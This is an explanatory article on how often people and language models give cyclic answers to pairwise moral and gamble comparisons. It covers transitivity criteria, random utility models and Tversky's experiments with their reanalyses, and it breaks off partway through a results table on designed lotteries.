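# How often people give cyclic answers to pairwise moral questions, and how language models compare

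## Pairwise moral questions and cyclic answers

A pairwise moral question describes two options and asks which is morally worse. Researchers put such questions to people, and now to language models, because comparing two options is easier than ranking twenty, and they can usually build a ranking from the answers. Sometimes, however, a respondent gives cyclic answers, judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so no ranking fits all three answers.

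Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example with three military targets in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. The three strikes would help the operation equally and differ only in their collateral damage. A strike on A will make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, a strike on B will damage an ally's tanks, and a strike on C will destroy an important religious site. Suppose a language model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and offers a respectable reason each time. No ranking of the targets fits those answers. If a, b and c stand for how wrong each strike is, the first two answers require a > b and b > c, hence a > c, while the third requires c > a. The model therefore could not have produced the answers by looking up each target on a fixed scale of wrongness.

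A triad is three options compared two at a time, giving three answers. A cycle is a set of strict answers that runs in a circle, as the three above do. A respondent has a strict preference between two options when she ranks one above the other, and is indifferent when she ranks them level. (Logicians use "preference" for judgments of better and worse as well as for wants, since the formal properties are the same.) Transitivity, which covers both cases, requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. If the respondent can also compare every pair, someone can assign numbers to the options that reproduce all her judgments if, and only if, those judgments are transitive. Many theorists think cycles are costly as well as untidy, partly because of the money-pump argument, in which a person with cyclic preferences pays for a series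 of trades and ends up holding what she started with. Some philosophers still accept cycles.

### Cycles and ties

Transitivity can fail without a strict cycle. "Preferences", in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but she has no cycle of strict preferences. A person who cannot say which of two neighbouring harms is worse, but sees a clear difference between the mildest and the gravest, is in the same position. This seems to be a limit on how finely people can tell harms apart, and it is much less puzzling than the judgments about the three targets.

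The usual question format forces respondents to pick one of two options, so it cannot distinguish a tie from a strict preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, call this the most common format for testing transitivity and object to using it for that purpose, because it records a strict preference whether or not the person has one. Someone who regards three harms as equally bad has a transitive view, but if she picks at random in each pair, her answers will form a strict cycle one time in four. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting respondents report ties. Without that option, some cycles in the data may come from ties, and researchers cannot tell which ones from the answers alone.

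### What random answers would produce

Three forced choices have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answer patterns. Six match the six ways of ranking three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Random answers therefore give an average cycle rate of 25%, where the cycle rate is the share of triads that are cyclic in one pass through the questions. A respondent at 25% does no better than random answering, so for most purposes the relevant scale is 0 to 25%, not 0 to 100%.

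Random answers are less likely to be free of cycles when the list is longer. Seven items, the number Wasson and colleagues used, make 21 pairs and 35 triads. There are 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 forced choices, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking of all seven items. A random respondent would therefore almost always give at least one cyclic triad, and would average 8.75, which is still 25% of the 35.

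There is also a ceiling. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, set out the classical way of counting cyclic triads without inspecting each one. For every option i, let sᵢ be the number of other options that the respondent ranked below it. A triad without a cycle always contains exactly one option that beats both of the others, so adding up the pairs of options that each option beats gives the number of triads without a cycle. The rest are cyclic:

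T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

If seven items form a ranking with no cycles, their scores are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 35, and T is zero. T is highest when every item beats exactly three others. The sum is then 21 and T is 14, so the cycle rate on seven items cannot exceed 40%. The limit is 50% for five items and falls towards 25% as the list grows.

Many studies report the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triads to this maximum. It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The coefficient is convenient but easy to misread when comparing studies, because random answers score about 0.375 on seven items and close to 0 on a very long list. It is sensible to print the number of cyclic triads expected from random choices next to the observed number, as statistical software documented by the University of Tübingen does.

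### Counting triads and counting respondents

If respondents compare every pair of seven items and answer at random, an average of 25% of triads (sets of three items) will be cyclic, but 99.76% of respondents will have at least one cycle. In real data, the gap between these two measures depends on how many triads each respondent faces and how the cycles cluster.

| Data | Cyclic triads | Respondents or answer sets with at least one cycle |
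|---|---|---|
| Random answers, seven items, one pass | 25% | 99.76% |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, cash gambles | 394 of 3,600 (10.9%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, gambles for gift certificates | 97 of 3,600 (2.7%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Wasson and colleagues, five language models, seven moral violations | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The two middle rows come from the same 18 students. Regenwetter and colleagues showed them five gambles of each kind and asked about each of the ten pairs 20 times, so each person answered 20 rounds of ten triads, or 200 triads, for each kind. The cycle rate fell by three quarters when the prizes changed from cash to gift certificates for things like sandwiches and movie rentals, but the share of students with at least one cycle hardly changed. With 200 chances to produce a cycle, even a fairly careful person will produce one, so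 the last column alone makes the two sets of gambles look about equally confusing.

In the bottom row, each answer set is one language model's responses to 21 pairs at one level of severity and in one order of presentation, with the more probable answer counted as the model's choice. Forty per cent of these sets contain a cycle, but only 1.9% of the triads are cyclic. The share of sets with a cycle shows how often no ranking could have produced all 21 answers, while the share of cyclic triads is closer to what most people mean by how often a respondent contradicts itself.

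The number of cycles in someone's answers does not show how many mistakes they made. Suppose a respondent follows a ranking of seven harms in every answer but one. If that answer reverses two neighbours in the ranking, no cycle appears, because the answers fit a slightly different ranking. If it reverses the top and bottom harms, each of the five harms in between forms a cycle with them, and the cycle rate is 5 in 35, or 14%. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items, where reversing a single pair creates one cycle or a hundred, depending on the pair. They conclude that a count of cycles, unless it is zero, is a poor guide to how far someone is from being transitive.

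### How a language model answers such a question

The experimenter sends the model a prompt, which is text containing the two options and an instruction. Wasson and colleagues showed two one-sentence situations, numbered 1 and 2, and told the model to reply with only the number of the morally worse one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer; above zero the answer can change from one run to the next. An experimenter can therefore take a single answer, ask many times and record how often each option comes up, or skip the draw and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token. Wasson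 and colleagues read the first-token probabilities. The two labels together took between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on average, depending on the model, so ignoring all other possible replies lost little information.

The choice among these methods can greatly change the cycle rate. For example, a model might give the answer that fits one particular ranking with probability 0.6 on each of a triad's three pairs. Taking the more probable answer on every pair gives no cycle, but drawing one answer per pair at random from those probabilities makes 24% of passes cyclic, close to the 25% expected from pure guessing.

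Some systems do not disclose first-token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. They also switched off reasoning in the models they did test, since they could not extract the probabilities after the models had reasoned. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on fables, ran into the same limits with several systems. The option with the highest first-token probability may also differ from the answer the model writes. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which the two frequently differed, more so in models that follow instructions badly.

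*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer out of ten open-weight models, using questions about political attitudes. It checked whether a model gave the same answer when the options were reversed or relabelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the larger models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when their output was restricted to a valid option, and 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own answers. The models were predicting how particular people would vote or reply, so the figures do not transfer directly to moral comparisons. Still, a moral test that relies on first tokens and a single order of presentation could also produce answers that depend on how the options are ordered or labelled.

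Some experimenters respond by averaging over versions of a question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimates a model's moral preference as the mean over several forms of the same question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) pools repeated answers over different prompts and both orders of presentation, then repeats its transitivity checks separately within each prompt and order. The separate checks are useful because pooling can itself create or remove a cycle.

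Repeated runs also reveal inconsistency that the cycle rate misses. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a respondent who follows a new ranking on each run never produces a cycle, while one who gives the same cyclic answers every time is perfectly stable. They asked three small language models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the best coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. Qwen had the worst on three of them, but its final rankings agreed best from one run to the next on all four.

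### Why compare with people

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how well language models judge long answers to questions, reports cyclic preference rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It is hard to say whether 4.7% is good, because the rate depends on how close in quality the answers were and on how the triads were scored. Respondents of any kind give cyclic answers more often when the options are nearly equal. The study treats a triad as untestable if one answer beat both others in the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can no longer complete a cycle. If an experimenter drops every triad settled by the first two comparisons, whether the shared option won both or lost both, random responding gives a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%.

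Answers from people to the same questions, scored the same way, would provide a scale for such numbers. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines are vital for interpreting tests of AI systems and need more rigour and openness than they usually get. Wasson and colleagues leave out the human comparison because whether a model's choices have any ranking behind them is a question about that model alone. They are right about that question. But a cycle is often offered as evidence that a model is unfit to make moral decisions, and there the comparison is hard to avoid, because the alternative to the model is usually a person. In a study by Regenwetter and colleagues, 18 students chose among gambles, each facing 600 triads over three sets of gambles. Every student gave at least one cycle, so all of them would have failed a standard that allowed none. Yet 52 of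 the 54 sets of answers were statistically compatible with preferences that were transitive at every moment but changed from one moment to another.

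## Transitivity when answers vary from one asking to the next

People often answer the same question differently when they meet it again, so a single cycle is weak evidence of a cyclic preference. A respondent who ranks x, y and z, but gives the answer that fits her ranking only 60% of the time on each pair, will produce a cycle in 24% of passes through the three pairs. A second respondent leans towards a cycle, judging x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x, each 60% of the time. She will produce a cycle in 28% of passes. These rates are too close to tell the two respondents apart from one pass, or even several.

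Because answers vary, researchers ask about each pair many times and study the probabilities behind the answers. Let P(xy) be the probability that the respondent picks x over y, which in a moral question means judging x the worse of the two. In a forced choice, P(yx) = 1 − P(xy). Transitivity is a condition on preferences, and it is not obvious what it implies for probabilities. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) reviews several proposals. A popular one counts a group as transitive unless cyclic patterns turn up more often than random answering would produce. This works badly with longer lists. Of the 1,024 ways to answer all ten pairs of five options, 904 contain a cycle, so people could give cyclic answers in 88% of passes through the pairs and still count as transitive.

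Most of the data below concern gambles, because researchers developed these methods there before applying them to moral judgments.

### One ranking with errors

The oldest approach assumes that the respondent has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. Weak stochastic transitivity requires, for every x, y and z:

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2

The weak utility model expresses the same idea with numbers. It holds if we can assign each option x a number u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when P(xy) ≥ 1/2. The model depends only on whether each probability is at least 1/2, so a respondent who picks x over y 51% of the time counts the same as one who does so 99% of the time.

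Wasson and colleagues add a strict 90% version, which they call the high certainty model. There must be one ranking that the respondent follows with high probability on every pair:

P(xy) ≥ 0.9 whenever the ranking puts x above y

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use the same threshold differently. They require P(xz) to reach 0.9 whenever P(xy) and P(yz) both do. They present this as more demanding than weak stochastic transitivity, but a respondent who never reaches 0.9 on any pair satisfies it automatically, including one who flips a coin every time. Pass rates under the two 90% rules are therefore not comparable.

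Strong stochastic transitivity also uses the size of the probabilities:

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ max{P(xy), P(yz)}

The rationale is that x and z are further apart than either pair of neighbours, so they should be at least as easy to tell apart. This can fail for reasons unrelated to cycles. Let x be breaking someone's arm and finger, y breaking only the arm, and z revealing a friend's secret. A respondent might judge x worse than y every time, but y worse than z only 60% of the time, because the two harms are so different. Adding a broken finger would hardly affect that second comparison, so she might judge x worse than z 62% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity would require 100%.

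People often violate the strong condition, so a language model that violates only that condition is behaving as many people do. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which each subject made 75 decisions. Ninety per cent of subjects satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 74% satisfied a moderate form, and 50% satisfied the strong form. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines the moderate form as requiring P(xz) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence of people violating the weak condition and plenty of evidence of people violating the strong one.

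### A ranking that changes between answers

The general random utility model drops the idea of error. Every answer comes from a transitive ranking, but the ranking may differ from one answer to the next. Formally, each option has a randomly varying value U, which in a moral question is its wrongness, and

P(xy) = Pr(Uₓ > Uᵧ)

The values may depend on each other in any way, provided that ties have probability zero. Equivalently, P(xy) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

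Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an academic adviser who always chooses the nearer of two meeting places and teaches in three different buildings during the week. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she ranked the places by distance on every occasion. Someone who cares most about suffering one day and betrayal another could answer moral questions in the same pattern.

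The model still rules a good deal out. Whenever a respondent ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. The first two must occur together with a probability of at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, so P(xz) cannot be lower than that. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

If another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, a mixture of rankings can explain his choices only if he chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would be too low for any mixture, but it would still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

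### Two examples in which the criteria disagree

Wasson and colleagues give two sets of probabilities to show that neither condition implies the other. In the first, P(xy) = 0.6, P(yz) = 0.6 and P(xz) = 0.4. Weak stochastic transitivity fails because the first two probabilities are above one half and the third is below it. The triangle inequality holds because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than 1. A respondent could produce these probabilities by using the ranking xyz 40% of the time and each of yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time. She would then put x above y in xyz and zxy (0.6), y above z in xyz and yzx (0.6), and x above z only in xyz (0.4).

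In the second set, P(xy) = 1, P(yz) = 1 and P(xz) = 0.5. The respondent follows the ranking xyz at least half the time on every pair, so Wasson and colleagues count this as satisfying the weak utility model. The triangle inequality fails because 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. If the respondent always ranks x above y and y above z, every ranking she uses must put x above z, yet she picks z over x half the time.

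With a value of exactly 0.5, this respondent violates weak stochastic transitivity. She picks z over x half the time and x over y every time, so the condition requires her to pick z over y at least half the time, but she never does. If she instead picks x over z with probability 0.51, she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but still violates the triangle inequality by a wide margin.

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preference, because someone can violate it even when each of their answers comes from a ranking, as with the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place. They also point out that the general random utility model is harder to satisfy. With three options, it permits two thirds of all possible combinations of probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity permits three quarters. With five options, the figures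 are about 5% and 12%.

In practice the two criteria usually agree. Regenwetter and colleagues (2010) applied both to the 54 sets of answers from their 18 students. Forty-nine sets passed both tests, three failed only weak stochastic transitivity, and two failed only the general random utility model. Chance alone would produce about that many failures.

### More than five options

With up to five options, if every triad satisfies the triangle inequalities, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities. With six or more, a broken triangle inequality still rules out the general random utility model, but satisfying all of them does not establish it, because the model also imposes conditions on larger groups of options. The full list has 910 constraints for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

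Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they worked from the rankings instead. Their program looks for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduce the 21 observed probabilities. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. If no such weights exist, the model fails.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Economists and machine-learning researchers often use "random utility model" in a much narrower sense, where each option has a fixed value v and the respondent adds a random error to each value before comparing them. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, so P(xy) depends only on the gap between vₓ and vᵧ, and rises as the gap widens. If x has the highest value and z the lowest, the gap between them is at least as large as the gap between either one and y. P(xz) is therefore at least as large as both P(xy) and P(yz), which is the condition called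 strong stochastic transitivity. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) stresses that the errors must be both independent and identically distributed for stochastic transitivity to follow.

The general version has no such consequence, since the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy it but violate even the weak condition. Studies of language models have tested both versions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true only of the narrow version. It rejects that version for nearly every combination of language model and dataset it examined, but its preferred explanation, several rankings with noise around each, is itself a general random utility model. Wasson and colleagues, by contrast, report that a language model failed the general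 version, meaning that no mixture of rankings fits its answers.

### Testing with a limited number of answers

Researchers have to estimate human respondents' choice probabilities from observed proportions. A person who answers each pair 20 times may violate a triangle inequality by chance, even if her underlying probabilities satisfy it. Order-constrained tests allow for this. If the observed proportions satisfy every inequality, the model fits and no further test is needed. Otherwise, the analyst finds the probabilities that make the data most likely while satisfying the inequalities, then calculates how much more likely the data would be without those restrictions. Because the best permitted values lie on the edge of the allowed region, the usual chi-squared distribution gives the wrong p-values, and the analyst must use a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions.

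The results of these tests depend more on the size of the violations than on their number. One respondent in Amos Tversky's 1969 study of gambles violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but by such small margins that the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Of the 54 sets of answers from the 18 students, 18 violated at least one triangle inequality, but only two did so significantly.

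Language models can face a stricter test than people. Wasson and colleagues could read the models' probabilities directly, so they had no sampling error to allow for and counted any violation beyond rounding error as a failure. A person with an equally small violation would usually pass. The share of models that fail an exact test is therefore not comparable to the share of people who fail a significance test.

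Significance tests also miss real violations. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents whose probabilities no mixture of rankings could produce, each answering every pair 20 times. The test caught 76.6% of them. They did not apply it to an experiment with three repetitions per pair, because that is too few for the method. Three repetitions reveal little about whether a person's preferences are cyclic. The respondent who leans towards a cycle 60% of the time on each pair would show a cycle in her majority answers in 32% of such experiments, and someone with no preferences who answered by flipping a coin would show one in 25%.

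Analysts can also use the same proportions to compute a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. Here the comparison is with an unconstrained model that permits any probabilities. If they initially treat all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, the Bayes factor is the probability that the true combination lies in the permitted region after seeing the data, divided by that probability before. Weak stochastic transitivity permits 120/1,024 of the possibilities for five options, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 8.53, however well the data fit. The general random utility model permits about 5%, so its maximum is around 20. Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for transitivity, and it can also show that the data are too weak to decide.

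Both methods use only the proportion for each pair, which can hide cyclic answers, as Birnbaum (2011) shows in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. For example, two people might each go through a triad 100 times. The first uses the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA about equally often and never gives a cycle. The second gives one cycle 66 times and the reverse cycle 34 times. Both choose A over B about 66% of the time, B over C about 66% of the time, and A over C about 34% of the time. Both sets of answers therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the second person's were cyclic on every pass.

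Regenwetter and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each answer is an independent draw, and they put other questions between repetitions to make the assumption more plausible. Birnbaum tested this assumption on their data. For 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to match better between rounds close together than between rounds far apart, which should not happen if the answers are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. This is a serious objection to the statistical method, though Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity in these gambles is weak.

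Birnbaum prefers true-and-error models, which use the whole pattern of answers. The experimenter asks each question twice within a block of trials, and the analyst assumes that the person's true preferences stay the same throughout the block. If she makes errors on a question with probability e, she will contradict herself on it with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. With error rates for all three questions, the analyst can estimate how many people truly hold each of the eight possible patterns, including the two cycles. To test transitivity, the analyst sets the share of both cycles to zero and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse.

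This method sometimes finds cycles. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) applied it to the choices 100 people made between gambles in 11 triads, which the original experimenters had built to provoke cycles. Three triads gave convincing evidence of cycles, with an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of people having truly cyclic preferences. In the first, 26 people gave the same cycle both times. The model fitted that triad poorly, so the 51% is doubtful, but it fitted the other two well. An earlier analysis by Birnbaum and a colleague put the share at about 1% for gambles modelled on Tversky's.

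### One dataset, several verdicts

A dispute over a brain-imaging study shows how much the criterion affects who counts as intransitive. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) looked for neural signs of intransitive preference in 30 people, who made each of the ten pairwise choices among five lotteries 20 times. They scored each person on an index of intransitivity and classified the 18 who scored above 0.3 as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reanalysed the answers with Bayes factors, counting a factor above about 3.16 as strong evidence.

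They compared weak stochastic transitivity and the general random utility model with two models that allow cycles. Those two use lexicographic semiorders, rules that decide on one attribute and move to the next only if the difference is too small. They assigned three people to the unconstrained model rather than to any of these four. The table applies their threshold to their published Bayes factors in several ways.

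| Criterion | People counted against transitivity, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original index above 0.3 | 18 |
| Strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity | 10 |
| Strong evidence against the general random utility model | 9 |
| Strong evidence against both | 8 |
| Assigned to a model that allows cycles | 7 |

The last row gives Brown and colleagues' classification. They assigned another 14 people to a transitive model (eight to weak stochastic transitivity and six to the general random utility model) and left nine undecided. The seven are not all proven cases of cyclic preference, because a model that allows cycles does not require them. For one of the seven, Participant 9, there was also strong evidence for the general random utility model.

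Two participants' results resemble the worked examples. Participant 25 had a Bayes factor of 3.32 for the general random utility model and 0.30 for weak stochastic transitivity, the same pattern as in the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Participant 23 showed the reverse pattern, with 0.01 for the general random utility model and 3.46 for weak stochastic transitivity.

Higher scores on the original index did not always mean stronger evidence against transitivity. Participant 5 only just reached the cut-off, yet the evidence against both transitive models was overwhelming. Participant 24 had one of the highest scores in the study, 0.42, but a Bayes factor of 11.21 in favour of the general random utility model, which is transitive. Of the 18 people the index had flagged, Brown and colleagues assigned six to models that allow cycles and three to a transitive model. For the other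 nine, 200 answers each were not enough to decide.

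## Thresholds and attribute switching as sources of cycles

A respondent can apply a sensible rule to every pair and still give cyclic answers, without making a mistake or changing her mind. Psychologists have proposed several such rules and tested them mostly on gambles, because an experimenter can set the prizes and probabilities exactly.

### Ignoring small differences

The simplest rule treats small differences as no difference. In a semiorder, which the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1956, each option has a value u, and the respondent prefers x to y only if x is ahead by more than a threshold δ:

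x over y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

In a semiorder, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, and she is indifferent if neither option is ahead by more than δ. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar follows this rule. Her strict preferences are transitive, although her indifference is not. If u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, then u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, so she prefers x to z. A semiorder therefore never contains a strict cycle.

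Forced choice can still produce a cycle. Suppose x is the worst of three harms, z is the mildest, and only x and z differ by more than the threshold. The respondent always judges x worse than z but chooses at random on the other two pairs. Her answers form a cycle if she judges z worse than y and y worse than x, which happens in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of passes through the three pairs. Someone who guessed on all three pairs would have the same cycle rate, but her cycles would be equally likely to go in either direction. With a semiorder, all the cycles go in the same direction, so an uneven split between the two directions does not prove that anyone has a cyclic preference.

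On a longer list, the cycle rate depends on the spacing. If a list has five equally spaced harms and the respondent can tell all of them apart except neighbours, three of the ten triads each have a 25% chance of a cycle and the other seven have none, so her average is 7.5%. If she also cannot tell apart harms two steps from each other, eight triads have a 25% chance and her average is 20%. In both cases the cycles would disappear if she could report ties.

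### Switching between attributes

When options have two attributes, a threshold can produce cycles in someone who is never indifferent. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore treats a small gap in IQ as no gap and picks the more experienced candidate. Say the threshold is three points, and the candidates are:

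| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A and B are within three points of each other on intelligence, so the employer chooses A for the extra experience. The employer chooses B over C for the same reason. But C is six points ahead of A, a large enough gap for the employer to choose C over A on intelligence. The employer will give these cyclic answers every time. This rule is called a "lexicographic semiorder". It is "lexicographic" because it considers the attributes in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second, and a "semiorder" because it uses a threshold.

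Under the similarity heuristic, a respondent ignores an attribute on which the two options are alike and decides on the one where they differ, without following a fixed order of attributes. Someone comparing two rescue plans with similar chances of success, for example, could choose the one that saves more people. If the plans differ clearly on both attributes, the heuristic doesn't apply and she needs another rule. Whether her choices form a cycle, and in which direction, depends on which differences look small to her and on that other rule. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper by Birnbaum and colleagues, lists a 1998 theory of this kind by Leland among the accounts that could violate transitivity.

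Cycles can also arise when the respondent ignores nothing. Tversky's additive difference model compares the options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up:

x over y if Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ is an option's value on attribute i, and φᵢ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. Suppose a second employer measures IQ gaps in units of three points and squares them, so that large gaps count disproportionately, and counts each year of experience as 0.75. A's extra experience counts for 1.5 and B's higher IQ for 1, so A beats B, and B beats C by the same margin. Between A and C, A's extra experience counts for 3 and C's higher IQ for 4, so C beats A.

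Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model guarantees transitivity only if every φᵢ is linear. In that case it gives the same choices as scoring each option separately and picking the higher score. He also suggested that people are more likely to score options separately if they see them one after the other, and more likely to compare differences if they see one attribute at a time. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people trade attributes off with ones in which they do not.

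### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed five gambles, a to e, to detect people using a lexicographic semiorder. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, with a probability 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so that a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge.

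He expected some people to ignore that small difference and choose between neighbours by the prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in probability between a and e is plain, so they would choose e. Someone whose threshold leads them to ignore differences of one step gives cyclic answers on three of the ten triads. Ignoring differences of up to two steps makes five triads cyclic, the most that five options allow, and ignoring up to three steps makes three cyclic again.

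Eighteen Harvard undergraduates first took a screening test that showed them the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e three times each. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the higher prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. They came back once a week for five weeks and made all ten comparisons four times in each session, giving 20 answers per pair. They had to choose one gamble each time, and knew that they would play one of their chosen gambles for money.

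Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction he had predicted. By his test, the violations were significant for five of them, while only one person's answers significantly contradicted the lexicographic semiorder. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

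Tversky argued, correctly, that the screening had no bearing on whether a given person violates transitivity. But because of the screening, the result of six out of eight doesn't show how common such people are. A follow-up with 36 new, unscreened students is more useful for that. Thirteen of them (36%) met the screening criterion on the original gambles. Only six met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he used smaller prizes 10 cents apart.

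These are shares of people who passed a screen, and passing does not require a cycle. For example, a student who ranked the gambles e, a, b, c, d would pass with transitive preferences. A student who flipped a coin for every choice would pass with probability 5/16 × 1/2, or about 16%, so six out of 36 is about what guessing would produce. The share for the original gambles is well above that.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students and built sets of applicants around the estimated threshold of each of the 15 who passed. When he took each student's majority choice for each pair, 30.7% of triads were cyclic. He calculated that the best-fitting transitive probabilities would give 19.9%, and the lexicographic semiorder 30.2%. But each pair was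 presented only three times, and coin flips would have given 25%. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and some denied them until they saw the record of their choices.

### Reanalyses and failed replications

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his significance tests. With the right one, only one of his eight participants still violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. They also tested whether some mixture of rankings could produce each person's answers in the gamble data, and again rejected transitivity for only one of the eight. If the ten students Tversky screened out would have passed, one person in 18 would have failed, which is about what chance would produce.

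Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies, mostly in the form of 107 datasets that pooled answers across people. The pooled proportions violated the mixture model in 12 of these datasets, but significantly in only four (3.7%), fewer than the 5% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pooling can hide cyclic preferences. If a third of a group held the same cyclic preference and the rest were spread evenly over the six possible rankings, the group's proportions would still satisfy the triangle inequality. The few studies with many answers from each individual are more informative. One found no significant violations among five people, and another found four among 12 birds.

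In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's with 18 students, adjusting the prizes for inflation and not screening participants. The two significant failures among the 54 sets of answers both came from one student, on different sets of cash gambles. They attributed these failures to chance. But both p-values were below 0.01, and two chance failures would be unlikely to come from the same student, so this student's preferences may really have been cyclic.

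Birnbaum reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Besides the estimate of about 1% for gambles modelled on Tversky's, he cites a 2015 study with Diecidue, which looked for cycles predicted by additive difference models and found very few people who showed them. The two groups still disagree about statistics. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, rejected Birnbaum's evidence that answers in the 18-student experiment were not independent, because his new test statistics had unknown sampling distributions.

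### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

The best evidence for cyclic preferences comes from lotteries of a different design. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) bases its lotteries on the same principle as nontransitive dice. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payouts: X pays £15, £15 or £3; Y always pays £10; and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chose the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

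They built ten triads of this kind and added a control triad resembling the lotteries in older experiments. One hundred students at the University of Warwick made all the pairwise choices twice, with other tasks in between. They could not report a tie. The table gives the results for three of the triads. A pass is one person going through a triad once.

| Triad | X | Y | Z | Passes with a cycle |
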